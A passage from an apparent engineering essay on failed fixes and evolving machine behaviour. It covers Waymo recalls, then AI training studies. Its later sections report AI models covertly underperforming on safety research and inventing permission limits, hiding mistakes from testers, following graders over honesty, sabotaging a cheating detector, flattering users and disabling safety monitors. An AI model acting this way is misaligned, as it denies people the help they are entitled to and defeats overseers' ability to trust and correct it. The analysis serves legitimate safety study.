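Four days later, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. Any team could usefully take the questions in that order, because stopping protects people while the engineers work on the rest. Waymo kept driving at those times, and when it announced a recall on 5 December, it said it believed its fixes were sufficient and had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

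The five November violations don't prove that the fix failed, because some of the cars may still have been running the old software, and Waymo gives 14 November as the date of the last citation it linked to the fault. The later violations are stronger evidence of failure. The district had counted 20 violations by 1 December, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists three more in December and one on 12 January, bringing the total to 24.

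Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 cars, on 10 December. The recall formally recorded a fix that every car had received by 17 November, so it changed nothing on the road. When Waymo filed it, the fix was already failing to stop the violations.

### What happened on 12 January

The incident of 12 January had a different cause. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that met an oncoming school bus at about 7:55 am. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote assistance centre the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car drove past before an assistant in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus, and the car behind followed.

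The November fix could not have prevented this. The car had stopped correctly, and it moved because a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. A remedy would have to improve what the assistant sees, the assistant's training or the procedure. The procedure could, for instance, keep the car still until the stop arm folds in, whatever the assistant answers. A later incident, on 14 January, involved a bus on a route for pupils with special needs.

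Evidence from before the fix suggests that the violations had other causes too. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it had repaired, but Austin alone had documented 19 violations by 20 November, so at least seven were either not explained by that fault or not yet linked to it. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards. The new prediction method can't have caused any that happened before the August release.

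Waymo also worked with the district to record the buses' lights in various patterns and conditions. The recordings could help if the cars were failing to recognise the signals, but they would not correct a wrong answer from an assistant.

### Whether Waymo should have stopped at school times

Waymo's best defence was that people drive worse. Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing its buses, and five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January. A pause could even increase the danger if passengers drove themselves instead.

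The district's police replied that about 98 percent of people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second, while Waymo received 24. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, since a whole fleet meets far more buses than one person does. But all the cars run much the same software, so a fix that works should reach every car, and the repeated citations were good evidence that Waymo had not yet found every cause.

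The pause, for a few hours on school days, would have been the better choice because it would have protected against the fault Waymo had found, any faults it had not found, and mistakes by its assistants. At least, Waymo could have kept empty cars off the bus routes during those hours. The car on 12 January had no passenger, so keeping it off the route would not have led anyone to drive instead.

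In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to determine whether the fix had been adequate. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Most of Austin's first 24 violations came before then, so the regulator must be counting a different set of incidents. In January 2026, the NTSB expected to need 12 to 14 months to determine the probable cause, and it has not yet done so.

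### Restricting the cars before a fix exists

Waymo acted differently when its cars drove into floods and roadworks. On 20 April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. The car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down but kept going. It ended up in a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

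The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads where and when the risk of flooding was high. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, calls this an interim remedy. In early May, Waymo was still working on the final remedy.

The restriction depended on knowing where floods were likely. On 20 May, a storm flooded parts of Atlanta before the weather service had issued a flash flood advisory. A journalist's Waymo got stuck in water three times on one trip, and a remote agent had to reverse it out twice. Waymo said official alerts were only one of its inputs, but it didn't answer a question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). A weather forecast wouldn't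 predict a burst main, so the car itself has to stop for deep water.

Waymo then paused its service in six cities. It was still using this remedy in November, when it suspended service in the San Francisco Bay Area because of heavy rain and flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026).

Waymo's cars drove into freeway roadworks again after a software fix. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures, which addressed planned roadworks. On 18 May, however, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

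This time Waymo waited for new software before returning its cars to freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, explains that the cars had failed to recognise construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. On 16 June Waymo began installing an update that corrected the priorities, improved recognition and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

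Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times from 1 October. Waymo narrowed its operating limits again on about 6 November so that its cars would encounter fewer closures, but three cars drove into coned-off lanes three days later. California then banned Waymo from its freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the state's regulator pointed out that these incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action.

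| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event in the recall report | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| Waymo restricted driving | No | The same day | In April and again on 19 May |
| Software fix | 5 to 17 November 2025 | Still in development in May 2026 | 16 to 29 June 2026 |
| Vehicles recalled | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| What happened next | Violations in December and January | Cars stuck in Atlanta on 20 May | 11 entries into closed lanes from 1 October |

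Restricting the cars was right, even though the restrictions sometimes failed. They reduced the number of dangerous encounters while engineers looked for a fix, and nothing suggests that they made anything worse. They failed when the cars didn't detect a dangerous condition or the company didn't know about it. A ban on all freeway driving avoids this problem, because a car can always detect whether it is on a freeway. Waymo adopted such a ban across the United States in November while it worked on another fix. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that this fix was not ready when the company announced the recall.

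In both the school-bus and construction faults, a reasonable aim (keeping out of a bus's way, or avoiding a hazard on the freeway) outweighed a more important one. Waymo changed the priorities each time. Any such change can upset the balance in other situations, so a team should then test those in which the demoted aim should still take priority. For example, after stopping a car from moving out of a school bus's way, the team should check that it still moves for an ambulance.

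### How often fixes fail

Failed fixes are common even in ordinary software. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin et al., 2011) sampled fixes for bugs found after release in four large operating systems, including Linux. Depending on the system, at least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the fixes were wrong and affected users. If one fix in five is bad, a release with three fixes has about an even chance of containing at least one bad one (1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent).

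Concurrency bugs, which depend on the order in which tasks run, were the hardest to fix, and 39 percent of their fixes were wrong. The deadlock on Deep Space 1 was a concurrency bug, so NASA's managers had good reason to distrust a patch written in a few days. Unfamiliarity with the code also played a part, as developers who had never touched the affected files made 27 percent of the wrong fixes. It therefore helps to have someone who knows the code review each fix.

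*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,331 fixes to Apollo and Autoware, the two open-source self-driving systems whose bugs Garcia and colleagues had counted. Two researchers who had contributed to both projects examined each fix. Common repairs involved path planning, the flow of data between parts, and configuration. The study found that some kinds of bug keep recurring and are harder to eliminate.

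It doesn't give a failure rate to compare with Yin's, because the researchers classified what each fix changed, not whether it lasted. They also included only fixes confined to a single file. These are easier to analyse, but the restriction leaves out repairs that spread across several components. Waymo's school-bus fault arose from a combination of two functions, and a fault like that may well need one of these broader repairs.

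Repeated bugs of the same category are a useful warning in a prototype. If a team has fixed three path-planning bugs in a month, looking for what the bugs have in common may be more useful than making a fourth fix of the same kind.

None of these figures measures how often retraining fails. A team that retrains a controller should probably expect a higher failure rate than Yin's, since retraining can change behaviours unrelated to the bug. The team can find its own rate by recording every fix and whether the behaviour came back.

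### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose a delivery robot cut in front of people in 2 percent of its encounters, and the team has retrained it. By the rule of three, the team needs about 150 encounters in which the robot never cuts in front of anyone to say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is now below 2 percent.

If the behaviour doesn't appear in 200 encounters after a fix, that shows only that its rate has fallen. The rate could still be 1.5 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is below 0.1 percent, the team needs about 3,000 encounters with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

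A good fix can easily fail this test. If the true rate is now 0.05 percent, half the target, the chance of 3,000 clean encounters is only 22 percent. At about 0.01 percent, a tenth of the target, the chance is 74 percent. A team should therefore decide before the test what it will do after one failure, or it will be tempted to explain the failure away.

The calculation also assumes that the old rate was 2 percent. If that figure came from two failures in 100 encounters, the true rate could have been 0.5 percent, and an unchanged robot would get through 150 encounters without a failure almost half the time. When the old rate is uncertain, a better test is to run both versions through the same number of encounters. If they are equally bad, each failure is equally likely to come from either one, and the chance that all five of five failures come from the old version is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent.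 Five failures in 250 encounters with the old version and none in 250 with the new one would therefore be good evidence of an improvement, but three against none would not.

Knowing what triggers a behaviour reduces the testing needed to check that it is gone. Suppose the robot cut in front of people only when they came round a corner, and one encounter in ten is at a corner. Its failure rate at corners was then 20 percent, so 14 clean encounters there are enough to show an improvement, compared with 150 encounters of all kinds. If the team is wrong about the trigger, the short test will have tested the wrong thing, so it is reasonable to run that test first and then confirm the result in ordinary use.

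The rule of three requires the encounters to be independent and varied, so 150 drives past the same parked bus would not qualify.

### The calculation applied to Waymo

The rule of three can also use time instead of a count of encounters. The machine has to run without a failure for as long as it previously took to fail three times. Waymo linked 12 citations to its school-bus fault over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. Just under two ordinary school weeks without a citation would have been the first evidence of an improvement, and about 18 weeks would have shown that the rate had fallen to a tenth. Waymo announced the recall less than three weeks after completing the fix, and Austin had reported another citation by then.

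Waymo said in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. That period includes about 20 school weeks, in which the old fault alone would have produced about 34 citations. Citations have therefore almost certainly become much rarer, by a factor of more than ten if the cars still meet as many school buses. They probably meet at least as many, since the fleet has grown. In January, Waymo reported thousands of school-bus encounters a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

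But a violation can lead to a citation only if the bus has a camera. A better check would be for Waymo to review its cars' recordings of a random sample of all their encounters with school buses. It's also unclear from the months without citations which change worked, because the November release contained other improvements for school buses besides the fix, and Waymo has changed its software since.

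A staged release offers a cleaner comparison. From 5 to 17 November, Waymo's fleet was moving from the old software to the new, so both versions were running on the same streets. If a team chooses at random which machines get a fix first, and logs the software version with every encounter, any difference in failures is probably due to the new version. If the behaviour is dangerous, the team should restrict the machines still waiting for the fix.

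### When the count has to start again

Teams often test a machine by running it, fixing what goes wrong and running it again, adding up the hours. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, object to using the total hours as proof of safety. If a team stops counting a failure as soon as it has a fix, no number of failures can count against the machine. To justify excluding a failure, the team would have to show that it had found the true cause and that the repair had removed it, which is especially hard if the repair involved retraining.

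A fix may also introduce a new fault. Koopman, Kane and Black conclude that a team relying on field tests alone must restart the count after every fix. If a team's robots meet 500 people a week, 3,000 encounters take six weeks, so a team that changes the software every two weeks will never finish the count.

The alternative is to combine testing with analysis that shows which earlier evidence still applies. For a small change to ordinary code, engineers may be able to prove that the new lines run only in certain situations, so evidence from other situations carries over. For a rule added on top of a controller, they can run old recordings through the rule to see when it would have intervened. If it would have intervened in 40 of 3,000 encounters, the other 2,960 still count as evidence, provided that the controller and everything else are unchanged.

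A retrained controller is harder to check, because training can change every weight in the network. The team can feed recorded sensor readings to the old and new versions and compare their commands. If the commands match throughout an encounter, the old result is still good evidence. Otherwise, the recording is useful only up to the first difference, because after that the machine would have moved differently and its sensors would have picked up something else. The team then has to continue the encounter in simulation or repeat it with the real machine.

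A change can cause a regression in behaviour that seems unrelated to it. Waymo's August release introduced a new way of predicting other road users' movements, which caused a problem with how its cars waited for school buses. Running recordings of earlier stops for school buses through the new version might have revealed the problem before the release reached the fleet. A team should therefore keep recordings of the situations that matter most, including every situation in which it has removed a behaviour, and run each new version through them.

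## Managing dispositions that change with further training and use

Replaying old recordings shows whether a new version repeats known mistakes. But retraining can produce tendencies that no earlier version had, and a machine that learns or keeps notes during use can change between versions. The team therefore has to keep measuring the machine's dispositions.

### How training changes what it doesn't target

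Suppose a delivery robot hurries through doorways in 20 of 100 runs. It arrives on time in 16 of those 20 runs (80 percent) and in 48 of the other 80 (60 percent). The team trains the next controller to imitate only the 64 on-time runs. The robot hurried in a quarter of them, so a controller that copies them faithfully will hurry 25 percent of the time instead of 20. Hurrying may not save time, because the robot might hurry mostly when it has also chosen the shorter route, and the route may be what makes it punctual.

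Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for such side effects. Let ω be the factor by which training changes the probability of a run, and let s be 1 if the run shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the trait's rate = average of (ω × s) − (average of ω) × (average of s).

In the example, ω is 0 for the 36 late runs and 100/64 for the others. The average of ω × s is 0.25, the average of ω is 1 and the average of s is 0.2, so the rate rises by 0.25 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Biologists know this formula as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. Calculating ω requires both the old and the new version, so the formula can explain a past change but can't forecast the next one.

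Soubki and colleagues trained small language models to answer multiple-choice sums. Each question came with a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. With four options, following a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing, and it was probably easier for such small models to learn than arithmetic.

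Predicting how training will change a behaviour requires measuring beforehand how common the behaviour is and how well it scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a training method in which the push towards a behaviour in each batch is proportional to the share of attempts that show it, multiplied by their average advantage over the other attempts. Using both numbers predicted later behaviour better than using the starting rate alone. If two behaviours have the same advantage, one that appears in 1 percent of attempts gets a tenth of the push of one that appears in 10 percent, but its push grows as it spreads. A rare behaviour with a large advantage can therefore look harmless at first and then quickly become common.

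Some changes come in distinct stages. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that learned to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and in a random place in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. Later it went straight to the top-left area, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. After further training, it went to the cheese wherever it was. The last two stages would have looked the same in a test that always put the cheese in that corner.

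### Training on the machine's own output

Developers often train a new controller on runs from the old one. If the team with the hurrying robot does this repeatedly, and hurried runs keep the same advantage in punctuality, the odds of hurrying rise by a third each round. After five rounds, the robot hurries in 51 percent of its runs. A similar loop may have led OpenAI's models to mention goblins more often. The team can catch this early by checking whether any habit is more common in the runs kept for training than in all the runs.

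Deleting every visible example of a disposition from the training data may not stop a model from acquiring it. In a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, researchers told a language model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers became more likely to prefer owls. Bored Panda's *Scientists Taught AI To Love Owls, Then Discovered Something Disturbing* reports that the preference generally transferred only if the two models had the same starting weights or closely matched base models.

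*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Owls appeared in 56 percent of answers to a set of test questions in the first generation and in 21 percent in the tenth. The original model, which had never learned the preference, mentioned them in none of 300 answers. The experimenters also tracked the preference with a probe, which measures the model's internal activity. In the tenth generation, the probe reading was still 47 to 58 percent of its level in the first owl-loving model, depending on where in the network it was taken. Counting owl mentions alone would therefore have overestimated how far the preference had faded.

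A robot's controller may not pass on habits this way. Still, a team that wants to remove a habit has reason to start the replacement from a different base model as well as filter the data.

### Learning and memory during use

A machine can change its behaviour while its weights stay the same, because it stores maps, notes or past conversations and acts on them later. A robot that once noted "bin 4 is empty" may never check bin 4 again. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a worse case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, often added instructions for its later iterations on how to hide mistakes or odd behaviour from testers.

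To find out whether memory causes an anomaly, a team can run the machine with its memory cleared, then copy the original memory to a second machine and see whether the anomaly appears there. This works only if the team has saved the memory along with the software version, because otherwise it can't restore the machine to the state in which the anomaly occurred.

Some robots also learn new weights from their work. In *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence trained robots on their own attempts and on corrections from people who stepped in. A second model estimated how close the robot was to success, and training favoured actions that improved its prospects more than expected. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, the robots got more than twice as much done per hour and failed about half as often. The team retrained the robots in rounds,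 so it could test each new version before using it.

A robot that updates itself continuously offers no such pause. Separate learning also leaves less evidence about each controller. If 20 robots share one controller and each has 150 encounters without a failure, the rule of three puts their failure rate below 0.1 percent. If each robot has learned separately, there are 20 controllers, and the same record puts each one's rate only below 2 percent. It is usually better to pool the robots' experience, train one new controller and release it to the whole fleet in stages.

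### What European law asks of evolving machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. For machines that operate with some autonomy and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", it requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to cover hazards from the intended evolution of that behaviour that are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale.

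The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. A log of the safety software versions installed after the sale must remain available for five years. If a safety component uses machine learning and its behaviour evolves, an outside body must take part in assessing the component.

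The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A controller that learns on the factory floor clearly qualifies, but the status of one that the manufacturer trained once and then froze is less certain. Retraining can matter legally even for a frozen machine, because the law can treat someone who changes a machine after its sale as its manufacturer. This can happen if the original manufacturer had not planned the change, and the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk so that the machine needs significant new protective measures.

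A limit on the task and movement space works whatever the controller has learned, like the block on the tokamak's coils. It protects people well from an arm behind a fence, but much less well from a delivery robot whose movement space is a crowded corridor.

### What to measure at each version

- The rate of every behaviour the team has removed or decided to accept, in the situations that trigger it.
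- Behaviours that nobody is trying to change, such as idling, speed near people, skipped steps and false reports of success.
- The average reward for attempts with and without each of these behaviours.
- Performance on tasks that differ only in one detail that shouldn't matter, such as the stated purpose or whether a tester is visible.
- Performance with the machine's memory cleared and with it intact.

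Both versions should do the same tasks from the same starting positions, because tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose the old version completes 160 of 200 tasks and the new one 150. If the versions had done different tasks, a gap of 10 could easily be luck. If they did the same tasks, the team can look at the ones where the results differ. If only the old version succeeded at 14 tasks and only the new one at 4, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3 percent of the time between equally good versions.

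Forecasts can't replace these measurements. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a contest to predict how training a language model to show more or less of one of 24 tendencies would affect the others. The best entry scored 0.36, where a useless forecast would score about 0 and the highest possible score was 0.85. It came first only because the scoring left out the predictions it had left blank.

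A good score on one test can hide a deterioration elsewhere. Gray Swan, a security company, compared how often models cheated in the same 25 scenarios, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. But in OpenAI's own tests, it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, which makes its good scores harder to interpret.

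A team can also compare a neural network's internal activity before and after further training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training a language model on a narrow subject leaves a bias in its internal activity that researchers can use to identify the subject. Such a comparison could give a team an early hint of what else the machine has learned from a training round, but little indication of how often it will act on it.

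### GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on safety research

In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that when they used GPT-6 Astra for safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project to test models for sabotage made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI published its investigation in November as *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*.

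On coding tasks that were technically the same, Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work looked like safety research and about 16 percent when it looked like research on capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI then left out certain runs to see which ones accounted for the difference. IT之家 gives the results:

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
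|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The last row links the gap to the model's ethical doubts but doesn't prove that they caused it. Astra expressed doubts more often about safety work, so the filter probably removed more safety runs, and the remaining tasks may have differed in other ways.

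The gap was close to zero early in Astra's reinforcement learning, the stage in which it learned from rewards, and grew to 6 points as that training continued. OpenAI found two possible causes. In certain tests, one of the graders used in training gave higher scores for quietly doing less than for either refusing openly or doing the whole job. Training on one dataset also made the model more likely to invent permission limits. When the researchers subtracted the changes that this dataset had made to the weights, the gap disappeared. But subtracting weight changes is not a normal way to train a model, other experiments didn't show that the dataset alone explained the behaviour, and OpenAI has not found the exact cause.

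When developers tried the obvious remedy of adding an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. It found no evidence in the model's written reasoning that the model was strategically obstructing safety research, but it can't rule out motives the model didn't write down.

### Refusing openly

Some of the tasks involved teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, likewise thought that an aligned model would simply tell the user it didn't want to help, so on this view the defect was the concealment.

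thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, takes a darker view and calls silent, selective sabotage of safety research perhaps the most misaligned thing a model could do, since it could let bad tendencies survive from one generation of models to the next. An OpenAI employee known as roon replied to such readings that the model seemed uncomfortable with training others to misbehave and was not pursuing a grand scheme.

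The evidence favours roon on the motive, but thezvi is right about the danger, which doesn't depend on the motive. An open refusal delays a researcher by a few minutes, whereas hidden underperformance delayed one project by days and could convince a team that a sound method doesn't work. Concealment is only part of the problem, because a model that openly refused most safety research would also be a poor research assistant.

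Developers can set training rewards so that a model scores higher for being honest. If a grader gives partial credit for a half-finished job and nothing for a refusal, a model with doubts about the job scores higher by doing part of it and not mentioning them. A warehouse robot that judges a load to be unstable should get a higher reward for stopping and reporting the problem than for carrying half the load and logging a completed delivery.

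OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning for 0.25 percent of safety requests and 0.11 percent of capabilities requests included a statement that it would withhold help without telling the user. These rates are probably underestimates, because most of the gap in the experiment came from runs with no such statement.

### Models that follow the grader

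A model that does what its grader rewards behaves identically to one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader and the developers agree. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. Any difference in behaviour between the copies shows how far the model follows the grader.

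They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish the task only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late | 87 percent | 9 percent |

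The difference between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model also sided with the grader on matters of style more often on average. Its choices between other authorities changed much less, so it had not simply become more responsive to the documents. Højmark and colleagues predict that more training with rewards will make models more likely to follow the grader, because doing so scores well in many tasks.

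That outcome isn't inevitable. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, and did not find the effect. The growth in o3 was also uneven between tasks, and the honesty test compared only two saved versions.

A theory of which training runs produce the effect would be more useful than a general warning. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research and three other organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several training set-ups. It predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, proposed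 a similar hypothesis based on a simpler model, in which reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough.

The reason is how often each strategy gets practice. Suppose a team can run 10,000 attempts. In a single environment, a trick that works only there can develop over all 10,000. If the team spreads the attempts evenly over 100 environments, each local trick has only 100 attempts in which to develop, while a strategy that works everywhere still has 10,000.

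Doing the task properly also works in every environment if the graders are accurate, so the prediction is a reason to improve the graders rather than narrow the training. Robot developers have good reasons to vary their simulations, as InnoCube's team did. The risk comes from combining highly varied training with a grader that has the same blind spot in every environment.

A controller that can't read needs a different test. If it might be reacting to signs of the judge, such as a camera on a tripod, the team can run the same task with the camera covered, removed or pointing elsewhere, and compare the movements.

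### How far cheating spreads

Learning to cheat in one setting can change behaviour in others. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it in environments where the cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to weaken the tool 12 percent of the time. Standard safety training improved its behaviour in ordinary conversations, but the model still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent.

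Preventing the cheating worked, as did making the safety training more varied. A stranger remedy, known as inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but this led to much less misbehaviour of other kinds. The usual explanation is that a model which cheats with permission doesn't learn to break rules in general. Højmark and colleagues caution that the method can still have unwanted side effects.

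In a later Anthropic experiment, misbehaviour spread less widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude in August 2026 on the worst environments they could find. This "Hacker Opus" cheated readily on graded tasks. On tasks with no sign of grading, it behaved as well as the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader easy to see.

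The two experiments used different models and training, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they are a good reason to test each new version with and without signs that someone is scoring it. For a robot, that means some runs without the test crew, floor markings and clipboards.

Good habits can spread as well. OpenAI devoted a small share of a model's training to realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests, and later harmful training eroded the traits less easily, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. The same resistance might also make a badly chosen trait harder to correct.

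### Two release decisions

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model began to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and bad ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI reported that the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the update. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. OpenAI also found that in some cases the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse.

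The user trial could not have settled the matter, because people often like flattery. Only the testers' unease pointed to the problem, and it was vague. A team can quickly make such evidence more precise by showing testers answers from both versions without saying which is which. If nine of ten testers find the new version more flattering, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only about 2 percent of the time.

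In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* mentions reports that the model had been more deceptive than its predecessors in internal testing.

With GPT-4o, OpenAI let good scores outweigh a concern that nobody had measured. With GPT-6.1 Astra, it had tests for the behaviour and had decided that failing them could stop a release. Shelving the model was the better-founded decision, and OpenAI lost little by it, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Nobody outside the company can check how much harm this prevented. A test isn't enough for a good decision, because the team also needs to decide in advance which result would stop the release.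 For a robot, that might be any increase in contact with people on the matched tasks, however much faster the new version works.

### Freeze, bound, retrain, roll back or retire

The sum that decides whether to remove a behaviour assumes that its rate stays the same. When the rate is changing, the trend matters too, and it helps to choose between five responses:

| Response | Evidence that favours it | What can still go wrong |
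|---|---|---|
| Freeze the weights and memory | The present version is acceptable, but its behaviour changes faster than the team can test it | Parts wear out and the surroundings change |
| Bound what the machine can do | Something outside the controller can reliably detect or prevent the dangerous action | The tendency grows inside the bounds |
| Retrain | The team knows what in the reward or data favoured the behaviour | Other tendencies change as well |
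| Roll back to an earlier version | The earlier version does better on the same tasks and still fits the hardware | Its old bugs return, and the newer memory may remain |
| Retire the machine or controller | The behaviour returns after repairs aimed at different causes, or could do serious harm that nobody can bound | Its recordings continue to train other controllers |

A freeze gives a team time to improve its safeguards. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements. A freeze with no condition for ending it tends to end when people get impatient, so it helps to write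 the condition down at the start.

Developers can also use these responses in sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways existing tests had not covered. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and improved the model's alignment. It then restored limited access, monitoring whole tasks and giving users more control.

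Rolling back is usually the best first response if a behaviour appeared with the latest version and the previous one was safe. It was right for GPT-4o because the old version was still available and users had been content with it. Teams often lose this option without noticing, for instance by installing a new camera when the old controller was not trained on its images. Running the previous version on the current hardware at every release keeps it usable. The team should also restore the old memory, or the earlier controller may act on notes that the later one wrote.

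Retraining makes the most sense when a small experiment has already reduced the behaviour, as Cowling's trimmed recordings did for the frozen arm. For GPT-6 Astra, subtracting one dataset's effects closed the gap, so training a comparison model without that dataset would be a reasonable next experiment. Until such a model exists, researchers can give safety work to a model that does it properly, as the researcher with the stalled project did.

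Retiring a controller is appropriate when the behaviour keeps coming back even though each repair addressed a plausible cause. The team should also label the retired controller's recordings so that nobody later uses them as ordinary training data.
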